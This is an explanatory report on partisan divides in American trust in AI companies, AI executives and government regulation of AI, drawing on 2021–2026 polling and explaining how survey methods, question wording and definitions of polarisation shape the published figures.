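# Public trust in AI companies and the party divide over AI

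## What people are asked to trust, and what polarisation means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with human thought, such as answering questions, writing prose or computer code, and recognising faces. Since late 2022, most people have encountered it through chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to what users type. The AI companies are the few firms that build the leading models behind such products or supply them at scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Trusting one of them means expecting it to act responsibly or in the public's interest, which is separate from liking or using its products.

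Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that public attitudes will shape both where AI policy should go and where it will go. Their review of polls, mostly American and British, found only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments was often not high either.

In the United States, where most of the polling takes place, these attitudes have begun to differ by party. The two main parties are the Democrats, on the centre-left, who generally favour more regulation of business, and the Republicans, on the centre-right, who generally favour less. Despite this difference, technology firms had a better reputation among Democrats than among Republicans for much of the last decade. The Harris Poll (2026) found in its yearly ranking of corporate reputations that this has reversed since 2024.

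Many Americans claim neither party. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist, reports in *Once More Unto the Breach* that about three-quarters of the electorate called themselves Democrats or Republicans in the 1950s and that fewer than 60% do now. Pollsters usually ask the rest which party they feel closer to, and some, including the Pew Research Center, count these "leaners" as members of that party. A "Republican" in a Pew table may therefore be someone who would reject the label. Fiorina doubts that most leaners are really partisans.

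### Four objects of trust

Pollsters ask about AI technology, the companies that make it, the executives who run those companies, and the government whose job is to regulate them. A headline such as "Americans distrust AI" does not distinguish among these four.

Questions about the technology may concern its effects or its reliability. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, and 52% were more concerned in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). People can be worried about AI without distrusting anyone in particular. When the polling firm YouGov (2026) asked whether people trust AI itself, 58% said not much or not at all. They may mean that chatbots get facts wrong, or that machines will one day escape human control. Respondents also have different technologies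 in mind. In Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology the term brought to mind, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

Surveys differ in which companies they ask about. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in "U.S. companies" to develop and use AI responsibly. That phrase covers a hospital chain that reads scans with AI as well as the firm that wrote the software, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion of OpenAI or Google. The Harris Poll asks about firms by name, but it covers six dimensions of reputation, which is broader than trust. Dreksler and colleagues say researchers measure trust indirectly, through questions about another party's reliability, integrity or competence. Answers to these questions can differ for the same company. For example,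 a person may be sure that Google can build a capable model but doubt what Google will do with it.

Executives are a separate matter because some of them, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and above all Elon Musk, are public figures. Pollsters usually ask whether people have a favourable or unfavourable view of them, which measures liking rather than trust. Musk backed Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign and then spent some months in his administration, so an unfavourable view of Musk may reflect an opinion of Trump rather than of Grok, the chatbot Musk's company makes.

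The government is the hardest of the four to define. No single American agency regulates AI; the president, Congress, existing agencies and the fifty states share the job. According to The Next Web (2026), months of deliberation and a scrapped executive order left the country without a coherent federal framework. The meaning of "the U.S. government" in a survey question also changes with the administration. People who answered Pew in 2024 were judging the administration of Joe Biden, a Democrat, but by 2026 the same words referred to that of Trump, a Republican. People can also distrust a particular regulator without distrusting regulation itself. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do so.

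An invented respondent shows how one person can answer some questions about AI favourably and others unfavourably. Carol keeps the books for a plumbing firm in Ohio and votes Republican. She uses ChatGPT every day to draft letters and check spreadsheets. She expects AI to do society more harm than good, because she doubts there will be any bookkeeping left for her daughter to do. She has no confidence in the companies, because she thinks they will release whatever sells. She has some confidence in the government to regulate them, because she voted for the president. In Pew's February 2026 survey, Carol would be among the 24% of adults who use chatbots daily, the 40% who expect AI to have a negative effect on society, and the 59% who lack confidence in companies. She would not be among the 67% who lack confidence in the government.

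A journalist who had only one of those answers could call Carol an enthusiast, a pessimist, a critic of big business or a supporter of the administration, even though none of the answers contradicts another. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, Carol may well change her mind only about the regulator.

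### Three meanings of polarisation

When answers like Carol's start to line up with party, commentators call it polarisation. Political scientists use the word for at least three developments, which a small hypothetical example can distinguish. In a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, each person wants strict rules for AI companies, light rules, or something in between. At the start the parties barely differ. Strict rules are the choice of 30 Democrats and 20 Republicans, light rules are the choice of 20 Democrats and 30 Republicans, and 50 people in each party want something in between.

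Issue polarisation happens when the two parties' supporters move towards opposite positions on a question. Suppose that 20 Democrats move from the middle to supporting strict rules, 10 more switch from supporting light rules to supporting strict ones, and the same numbers of Republicans move the opposite way. Sixty people have changed their minds without changing party, and the middle has shrunk from 100 voters to 60.

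Party sorting happens when people's views come to match their party more closely. In the starting example, the 20 Democrats who want light rules could become Republicans, and the 20 Republicans who want strict rules could become Democrats, without anyone changing their mind about the rules. Each party would then be far more uniform, but the electorate as a whole would hold the same views as before.

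| | Democrats (strict / middle / light) | Republicans (strict / middle / light) | Voters in the middle | Party gap on strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 / 50 / 20 | 20 / 50 / 30 | 100 | 10 points |
| After issue polarisation | 60 / 30 / 10 | 10 / 30 / 60 | 60 | 50 points |
| After party sorting | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 100 | 50 points |

A pollster who published only the share of each party that wants strict rules would report the same 50-point gap after sorting as after issue polarisation. The two cases differ across the electorate as a whole, where half of all voters would still accept a compromise law after sorting, but fewer than a third would after issue polarisation.

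People can also sort by changing their views and staying in their party. If the 20 Democrats who wanted light rules came to want strict ones, and the 20 dissenting Republicans came to want light ones, the bottom row of the table would be the same. Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, lists both routes and adds a slower one, in which older voters with mixed views die and younger, more consistent ones replace them. The evidence so far suggests that people more often change their views to suit their party than change party to suit their views, with abortion as a possible exception. Few voters are likely to leave a party over chatbots, so any sorting on AI probably happens through people changing their opinions.

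Fiorina uses "polarisation" only for the disappearance of the political middle, so a country can polarise without any change in the gap between its parties. In his example, 70 of 100 Democrats are liberals and 30 are conservatives, the Republicans are the mirror image, and 100 moderates belong to neither party. The moderates then all become liberals or conservatives, and half join each party in the same proportions as its existing members. No moderates remain, but each party is still split 70 to 30. Something like this happened over the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, when the Democratic Party included both the antiwar protesters and many of the blue-collar workers who beat them up.

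Scholars dispute how much of this the American public has gone through. Fiorina argues that the public has sorted but not polarised. Americans describe themselves as liberal, moderate or conservative in much the same proportions as fifty years ago, but among Democrats, liberals now outnumber conservatives five to one, whereas the two groups were equal in 1980. *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?* (Government Executive, 2013), a reply to Fiorina, treats sorting and polarisation as two sides of the same phenomenon because survey data show both rising together. Fiorina answers that under sorting the middle still exists but has no home in either party. The dispute is partly about wording, but the table above gives a reason to keep the distinction.

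Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters, and it can exist without any disagreement about policy. *Affect, Not Ideology*, by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, proposed it as an alternative to the debate over whether the public had polarised or sorted. It is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the researcher subtracts the rating of the other party from the rating of one's own. Suppose the same 200 voters all rate their own party 70. In each party, 60 people rate the other side 60 and 40 people rate it 30, which gives an average of 48 and a difference of 22 degrees. If 40 people in each party later lower their rating from 60 to 30, the average falls to 36 and the difference grows to 34, though nobody has changed their view of AI rules.

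The real average difference also rose, from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) attributes the rise to people growing colder towards the other party, while growing no warmer towards their own. These feelings also affect decisions unrelated to politics. In an experiment the paper describes, participants chose between two high-school students for a scholarship, and about 80% of partisans on each side picked the student who shared their party. Even when the other student had clearly better grades, the chance of choosing that student never rose above 30%. Party may similarly affect how people view a company they associate with the other side.

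### Three dates

Opinion about AI companies has moved against a background of three events.

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into ordinary use. By February 2026, 44% of American adults told Pew that they used it.
- January 2025: Trump succeeded Biden as president. His party had also taken the Senate and held the House of Representatives, the two chambers of Congress. The Washington Times (2026) describes the new administration's approach to AI as one of deregulation, new infrastructure and national competitiveness, along with the reversal of earlier federal oversight.
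- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, which fall halfway through a president's four-year term.

The midterms covered every House seat and 35 Senate seats (FOX 32 Chicago, *Election 2026*, 2026). Democrats flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, and were heading for about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). From January 2027, the new Congress will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block the president's nominees, but Trump remains president and can veto bills (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Mesa attributes the result mainly to the war with Iran, high prices and Trump himself. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that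 opposition to data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, also helped shape key races.

Between January 2025 and the midterms, Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress. In polls from that period, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI, but trust in AI companies, and in the government's ability to regulate them, had split along party lines.

On Pew's question about "U.S. companies", the share of Republicans lacking confidence fell from 60% in 2024 to 53% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. The figure for the whole public was 59% both times because these movements cancelled out, much as they do in Fiorina's account of sorting. The published percentages cannot settle whether this is sorting, because they combine mild doubt with complete distrust and do not show how many people changed their answer and how many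 changed their party.

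## How polls measure trust, and why their numbers differ

Pollsters decide whom to interview, what to ask, which answers to allow, how to correct a lopsided sample, and whom to count as a Democrat or a Republican. Any of these decisions can move a published figure by several points. In 2026, NBC News and Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published net ratings of AI that were 21 points apart, though neither had made a mistake.

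### Whom pollsters interview

Pew surveys all adults, while NBC News and Fox News survey registered voters, which leaves out non-citizens and citizens who have not registered. Some pollsters survey only likely voters. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battleground Update* (2026) surveyed 1,500 likely voters in 67 "battleground" districts, where both parties were competing for seats in Congress. Opinion in those districts may differ from national opinion.

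Pew reaches people through a probability panel, a standing group of survey-takers it recruits by random selection. It draws households from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, mails each one a letter with a small payment, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. Members receive $5 to $15 per survey and nearly always answer online. In the February 2026 survey on AI, 189 of the 5,119 respondents answered by phone.

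Few of the people Pew Research Center contacts end up in any one survey. Pew reports that 12% responded to its recruitment surveys, 74% of those agreed to join its panel, 40% of the joiners were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the members it then sampled took part. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3%. A probability panel is therefore also made up of people willing to take surveys, but no one can join it by looking for paid surveys.

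People join an opt-in sample by signing up with a survey vendor. The Harris Poll (2025) surveyed 2,000 registered voters from several opt-in web panels to limit the effect of any single panel's quirks. The Harris Poll describes the sample for its yearly reputation ranking, the Axios Harris Poll 100, only as online and nationally representative.

A margin of error means different things in random-sample and opt-in polls. Pew's margin for all 5,119 respondents is 1.6 points, which means about 95 in 100 random samples of that size and design would land within 1.6 points of the true figure, provided that people who refuse to take part think like people who agree. In an opt-in poll, the pollster doesn't know each person's chance of selection and can publish a margin only by assuming that the volunteers behave like a random sample.

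### What they ask, and which answers they allow

Pollsters use the word "trust" for different things. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about accuracy, specifically how much of the time people can trust the information AI generates. Pew asked about confidence in "U.S. companies", and 2% of respondents had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure. The published figure of 59% with little or no confidence combines "not too much" and "none". A writer could report the same answers more favorably, by saying that a third of Americans have at least some confidence in the companies, or more harshly, by saying that only 8% have quite a bit or a great deal.

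Naming a politician also changes the answers. For Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted the Trump administration to make AI rules that keep people safe. A great deal of trust was reported by 15%, and 39% had none at all. Two months later, Pew asked adults about "the U.S. government", and 1% had a great deal of confidence while 26% had none. The two scales are not identical, but Trump's name probably led many people to choose more extreme answers.

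The options a poll offers can affect its results more than any single word in the question. *AI Toplines* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation. When voters chose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When they chose between the same ban and compulsory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. A headline reporting that 63% of voters want a ban would quote the poll correctly but mislead readers, because most of that support disappears when a milder rule is available.

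Middle options have a similar effect. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% were "equally concerned and excited". In the same month, AIPI used a scale with "totally neutral" at its centre and found 18% excited, 56% concerned and 19% neutral. The concerned shares are close, but the excited share is twice as high in AIPI's poll. One likely reason is that people with both large hopes and large fears fit Pew's middle answer well but AIPI's badly, so they have to pick a side in AIPI's poll.

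Changes in a question's wording can also affect trends. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", and later versions dropped "computer programs". The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, so the change probably had little effect on the trend.

### Weighting and party

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses. If graduates make up half of a sample but only a third of adults, the pollster counts each graduate as two-thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a third. Pew weights on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, 2024 vote and frequency of internet use, among other things. AIPI weights on gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting removes a bias only if the pollster weights on a trait connected with the opinion being measured. Internet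 use is an obvious candidate in polls about AI.

Weighting also reduces precision, because it makes a few people count for a lot. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.68 for its 1,330 adults, which makes them about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. Not every pollster includes this loss in its margin of error. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published a margin of 4.1 points for 963 voters, including the design effect. NBC News (2026) published a margin of 3.1 points for 1,000 voters, which matches the formula for a simple random sample. Most of the difference between the two margins comes from how they were calculated.

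How a poll assigns people to parties matters most for this subject. In Pew's panel, 28% call themselves Republicans and 27% Democrats. Adding leaners, the independents who lean toward a party, raises these shares to about 46% and 49%, so roughly two in five people in each group are leaners. In NBC's poll, adding leaners raises each party's share from about 30% to 42%. AIPI and Quinnipiac count leaners as independents. Quinnipiac asks only whether people are a "Republican, a Democrat, an Independent, or what".

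An invented example using Pew's proportions shows how counting leaners can change the party gap. Suppose that 70% of self-described Democrats and 60% of Democratic leaners distrust AI companies, compared with 48% of self-described Republicans and 58% of Republican leaners. The party gap is 22 points if a pollster leaves leaners out and 14 if they are included. Real leaners may not be nearer the middle on AI, but where they are, two polls can show different party gaps even if people answer both the same way.

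Pew also takes respondents' party affiliation from an earlier survey instead of asking again. People therefore cannot change their stated party to fit the AI answers they have just given, but anyone who has recently switched parties will be counted under their old one for a while.

### The margin on a party gap

The gap between two parties has a wider margin of error than either party's figure, because chance affects both figures. The gap's margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Pew's margins are 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, which gives 3.2 for the gap. The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 1,150 adults and has margins of 6.7 and 5.9, which gives 8.9. Pew's 12-point gap in confidence in companies is nearly four times its margin, but in a poll of AP-NORC's size the same gap would exceed the margin by only about 3 points. Republicans were a point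 more doubtful than Democrats in 2024, and Democrats are now 12 points more doubtful, a change of 13 points. If Pew's 2024 party samples were about as precise, the margin on that change is about 4.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

The Harris ranking warrants more caution. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputation and the two with the worst, and counted nominations for a brand toward its parent company. The 100 companies named most often made the list. A second group of 18,523 people then said which of the 100 they knew, and each person rated two of those they knew on six dimensions of reputation. Harris combines these ratings into one score per company, each based on about 325 respondents.

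All of those respondents are at least somewhat familiar with the company they rate. If half the country has never heard of a company, its score comes from the other half, and that score can change as more people hear of the company, even if nobody changes their mind.

Harris reports scores by party, so the size of the party samples matters. The following calculation assumes that each company's 325 raters include about 120 Democrats and 120 Republicans, and that individual scores have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 20 points. Harris does not state the party counts or the standard deviation.

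- The standard error of one party's average is 20 divided by the square root of 120, or 1.8 points.
- The standard error of the gap between two such averages is 1.8 times the square root of 2, or 2.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.
- A change in the gap between two years compares two such gaps, which multiplies the margin by the square root of 2 again, to about 7.

A design effect like Annenberg's would raise these margins to between 6 and 7 points, and to about 9. So if Democrats scored a company 2 points above Republicans last year and 4 points below them this year, the apparent reversal could be chance. Among 100 companies, about five should show a change of more than 7 points by chance alone. The partisan reversal that Harris reports is more reliable because it concerns technology companies as a group, and averaging five companies would cut the margin on a change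 to about 3 points.

### Why NBC and Navigator disagreed about AI

NBC's figures were 26% positive and 46% negative. Seven months later, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) put AI at 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable. A Fox News survey, reported in Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026), and Navigator's own September result help explain the difference.

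| Poll | Date (2026) | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 Feb–3 Mar | 26 | 46 | 28 | −20 |
| Fox News (Balara) | 17–20 April | 43 | 54 | 3 | −11 |
| Navigator Research | September | 42 | 51 | 7 | −9 |
| Navigator Research | 1–5 October | 46 | 45 | 9 | +1 |

NBC asked voters to rate their feelings as very positive, somewhat positive, neutral, somewhat negative or very negative, and 27% said neutral. Only 9% of Navigator's respondents gave neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view. The neutral option doesn't fully explain the gap between the two polls. Splitting NBC's neutral voters evenly would give roughly 40% positive and 60% negative, leaving the net rating at −20. Matching Navigator's result would require about 20 of the 27 points to move to the favourable side and none to the unfavourable.

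The Fox poll suggests how neutral voters divide when they have to choose. It covered the same population as NBC's poll, also by phone and text message, seven weeks later, but hardly anyone gave a neutral answer. Its favourable share was 17 points higher than NBC's and its unfavourable share 8 points higher, so people without a strong view seem to favour AI by about two to one. On that reading, the neutral option accounts for about 9 of the 21 points.

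Differences in the population polled explain almost none of the difference between the polls' numbers. Navigator refers to "Americans", but *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) describes the December wave of Navigator's polling as a sample of registered voters, the same population that NBC and Fox polled.

Most of the remaining difference between the polls may come from when they were taken. Navigator's September rating is within two points of Fox's April rating, and Navigator's net rating then rose 10 points in a month. Assuming 1,000 respondents in each wave, the margin of error on that change is about 8 points, or 11 with a design effect like Annenberg's, so part of the October recovery may be noise. The 9-point gap between NBC and Fox is no more certain, with a margin of error of about 8 points before any design effect.

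Part of the same gap could instead come from how pollsters recruit respondents. Navigator's December poll used an opt-in online panel, though the pollsters checked respondents against a voter file and matched the sample to registered voters on demographic traits. People who join such panels may use AI more than other people do. In that poll, 77% said they used AI. Two months later, 49% of adults in Pew's survey said they used chatbots, but Pew's question was narrower.

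In Navigator's October poll, weekly AI users made up 56% of the sample but only 35% of the people with an unfavourable view. This implies that about 28% of weekly users were unfavourable, against about 66% of everyone else. For every 10 points by which a panel overstates weekly use, its unfavourable share would be about 4 points too low. Separating this effect from a real change in opinion would require two polls in the same week, with the same wording and different recruitment.

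Newspapers tend to leave out neutral answers. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reported NBC's figures of 26% positive and 46% negative, and ranked AI third from the bottom by net rating. In the same poll, 22% of voters felt very negative about AI, a smaller share than for either party or any politician on the list. Only the Pope and the comedian Stephen Colbert had lower shares. Many voters mildly disliked AI or were indifferent to it, so the headline's "hate" is too strong a word for most of them.

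### Testing messages

Campaigners also use polls to find out what to say. In a message test, the pollster reads out an argument, often alongside a rival one, and counts how many people agree. The results show which wording wins agreement from people who have just heard it, but they are a poor guide to what those people thought beforehand.

In Cousens and colleagues' poll for Navigator, respondents read an argument for building more data centres and one of two replies. The reply calling for consumer protection and for technology companies to pay their share beat the argument by 44 points, while the reply calling for construction to be slowed or stopped, with a line about making "tech billionaires even richer", beat it by only 4. Opinion of data centres was the same in both cases.

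Several groups that publish or commission polls on AI want tighter control of AI companies. Navigator Research produces material for progressive campaigners, and its *Government Shutdown Week 2* shows advocates which arguments strengthen support for Democrats. Tech Oversight campaigns against the largest technology firms, and its *Big Tech on the Campaign Trail, Another Google Remedy Trial* calls a British data-centre deal a "monopoly merger". AIPI favours mandatory safety rules, and the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. NBC and Fox, by contrast, each hire one Democratic and one Republican polling firm to work together.

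A sponsor's leaning doesn't necessarily distort its sample. Navigator's October poll found a more favorable rating of AI than NBC's or Fox's did. The leaning is easier to see in the questions these groups choose and the arguments they present to respondents. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a July 2026 poll in which voters in battleground districts chose between two statements about AI chief executives. Sixty-five percent chose the one describing them as "part of a corrupt elite who profit off of harmful, addictive products" and use the money to manipulate politics, while 22% preferred a more positive statement.

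In the same survey, Navigator also asked about AI companies in neutral terms, and 23% were favourable and 65% unfavourable. The same share, 65%, agreed with the harshly worded statement, which suggests that the wording did not create the hostility, though it may have exaggerated it. Only 35% had a very unfavourable view of the companies, and few people with a mildly unfavourable view would have described them so harshly themselves. Because the only alternative was praise, people may have chosen the criticism only because it seemed nearer the truth. The statement also combines corruption, addictive products and political manipulation, so a person who believes one of these has a reason to agree with all of them.

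Plain questions about individual executives give much lower figures, partly because many people do not know who the executives are. In Tech Oversight's poll, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Sam Altman. Someone who has never heard of Altman can still agree that people like him are corrupt.

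## Worry about AI and trust in AI companies since 2021, by party

Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the spread of AI six times since 2021, but has asked about their confidence in companies and in the government only twice, in August 2024 and February 2026. Republicans were much more worried than Democrats at first, but the parties were equally worried in 2025. The parties had the same level of confidence in companies in 2024 but had moved apart by 2026. The party that was more confident in the government in 2024 was the less confident one in 2026. Other pollsters have asked similar questions over shorter periods, and some of their results do not fit a simple pattern of one party warming to AI while the other cools.

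### Worry about AI

The table below shows, in percentages, the answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI in daily life. The last two columns show the "more concerned" share in each party, including leaners, for three of the six waves.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Democrats, more concerned | Republicans, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
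| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | about 46 |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | | |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | | |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 51 | 50 |
| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | | |

The Democratic figures come from Anderson and Bishop, who put concern among Republicans at 50% in 2025, down 9 points from 2023. The 2021 Republican figure is an estimate because Tech Brew (2025) reports only that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned.

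Almost all of the national rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the concerned share went up by 14 points. The December interviews took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, probably too soon for most people to have an opinion of it. Since 2023 the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, a range within sampling error, even as people have heard more about AI. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about it rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

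National worry about AI has been nearly flat since 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Up to 2023, worry had risen by roughly 13 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. By June 2025, it had fallen 9 points among Republicans and risen another 5 among Democrats. Each party, including leaners, makes up a little under half of the panel, so the Republican change lowers the national figure by about 4 points and the Democratic change raises it by about 2.5. The net fall of a point or two matches what Pew recorded.

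Pew surveyed 5,023 people in June 2025. The margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 3 points with a sample that size, so the 1-point difference is effectively a tie. The parties' other answers were also similar, with about one in ten people in each party more excited than concerned.

McClain and Park break the June 2026 national figure of 52% down by age but not by party, so the 2026 party figures have to come from other pollsters. The closest substitute is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey that asked in February–March and again in June–July whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. In the first wave, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact, and in the second, 41% and 36% did. With about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans in each wave,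 and Annenberg's design effect, the margin of error on a party gap is about 7 points, which neither the 7-point gap nor the 5-point gap clearly exceeds. The second wave adds little independent confirmation because 1,241 people answered both.

Annenberg's more specific questions make it more believable that Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do. Across two waves, Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life, and Democrats were more negative on all thirteen. The gap is 4 points on medical research, where few people in either party expect harm, and 6 on mental health. On privacy it is 9 points, though large majorities of both parties are pessimistic (74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans). On education it is 13. The widest gap, 21 points, is on the environment, which the parties disagreed about long before chatbots existed. There, 58% of Democrats and 37%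 of Republicans expect harm.

Polls on the pace of AI development also show a modest party gap. In May 2026, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). Five months later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) still reported concern about its speed in both parties.

The party gap is much wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were "very serious", against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. A 24-point gap is too large to be chance. Annenberg's summer figures do not support the explanation that the parties are equally likely to worry but Democrats worry more intensely, because 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans chose its strongest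 answer, "very negative". Either the word "risks" divides the parties more than the word "impact" does, or something changed between July and September. Company leaders' calls for a slowdown, which Trump opposed, became a public argument at about that time. A single poll is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In 2021 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats by about 15 points. In June 2025 the parties were equally worried. By the second half of 2026 Democrats were probably more worried, by 5 to 10 points on most questions.

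### Confidence in companies and in the government

In the February 2026 survey, Pew asked the same 5,119 people how much confidence they had in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively and in U.S. companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew had used the same wording in August 2024, and it asked the two questions in random order so that neither could consistently influence answers to the other. The figures below are the percentages who answered "not too much" or "none", from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

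| Little or no confidence in | Group | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government | Republicans | 70 | 61 | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54 | 74 | +20 |
| | All adults | 62 | 67 | +5 |
| U.S. companies | Republicans | 60 | 53 | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59 | 65 | +6 |
| | All adults | 59 | 59 | 0 |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats were. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans. This 29-point swing came from Democrats becoming 20 points more doubtful and Republicans becoming 9 points less doubtful. It is more than six times the margin of error for such a change, which is about 4.5 points. The equivalent swing on companies was 13 points, and the two parties contributed to it almost equally.

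Most of the change in trust in the government on AI had probably happened by the spring of 2025. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults that March, two months into Trump's second term, Anderson and Bishop found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. The wording differed from the 2024 question, so the results are not directly comparable, but Democrats were already 18 points more likely than Republicans to express distrust. The obvious reason is the change of president, which also brought the reversal of earlier federal oversight of AI.

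Republicans have grown more confident in the government, but most still say it has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July wave, 58% of Republicans said so, up from 53% in the spring, as did 80% of Democrats, up from 77%. The Republican increase is within the margin of error. A Republican can think Trump's officials are capable of regulating AI and still want them to do more.

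Comparing these results with those on worry shows where the parties differ. The gap column is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one.

| Question | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41 | 36 | 5 |
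| AI is moving too fast | YouGov, May 2026 | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| Little or no confidence in companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65 | 53 | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in the government | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 53 | 29 | 24 |

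Apart from the September result, the parties differ least over what AI will do and most over who should oversee it. The comparison is rough because the questions offer different numbers of answers and only some of these pollsters count people who lean toward a party with that party. The difference between 9 points and 12 is therefore too small to mean much.

### Scores for individual companies

Unlike Pew's questions, the Harris Poll's reputation ranking covers companies by name. Axios (2026), which publishes the ranking with Harris, reports some of the scores by party. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The margin of error on that 11-point increase is 7 to 9 points, so the gap almost certainly widened, though the true increase could be considerably smaller or larger. Axios lists TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X among the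 other companies with a widening gap.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, is the exception. Its party gap was 1 point, and it ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios notes that AI companies with narrow gaps generally score better, but this is partly arithmetic. If both parties give a company 70 and Democrats then lower their score to 58, the gap grows from 0 to 12 and the company's average falls to 64. A lower score from one party tends to produce both a wide gap and a poor rank, so the two are not separate evidence that partisanship hurts a company.

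Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, in which the company refused to let the military use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, probably does not explain its position. YouGov (2026) places the public dispute in March, and The Harris Poll finished its company ratings on 3 March, so few of Anthropic's raters can have been reacting to it. When YouGov asked on 6–9 March whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their products, Democrats said yes by 64% to 10%, while 47% of Republicans thought the military should be able to use the tools as it liked and 24% sided with the companies. A similar reaction among Harris's raters would also have divided the parties, with Democrats rating Anthropic higher than Republicans did.

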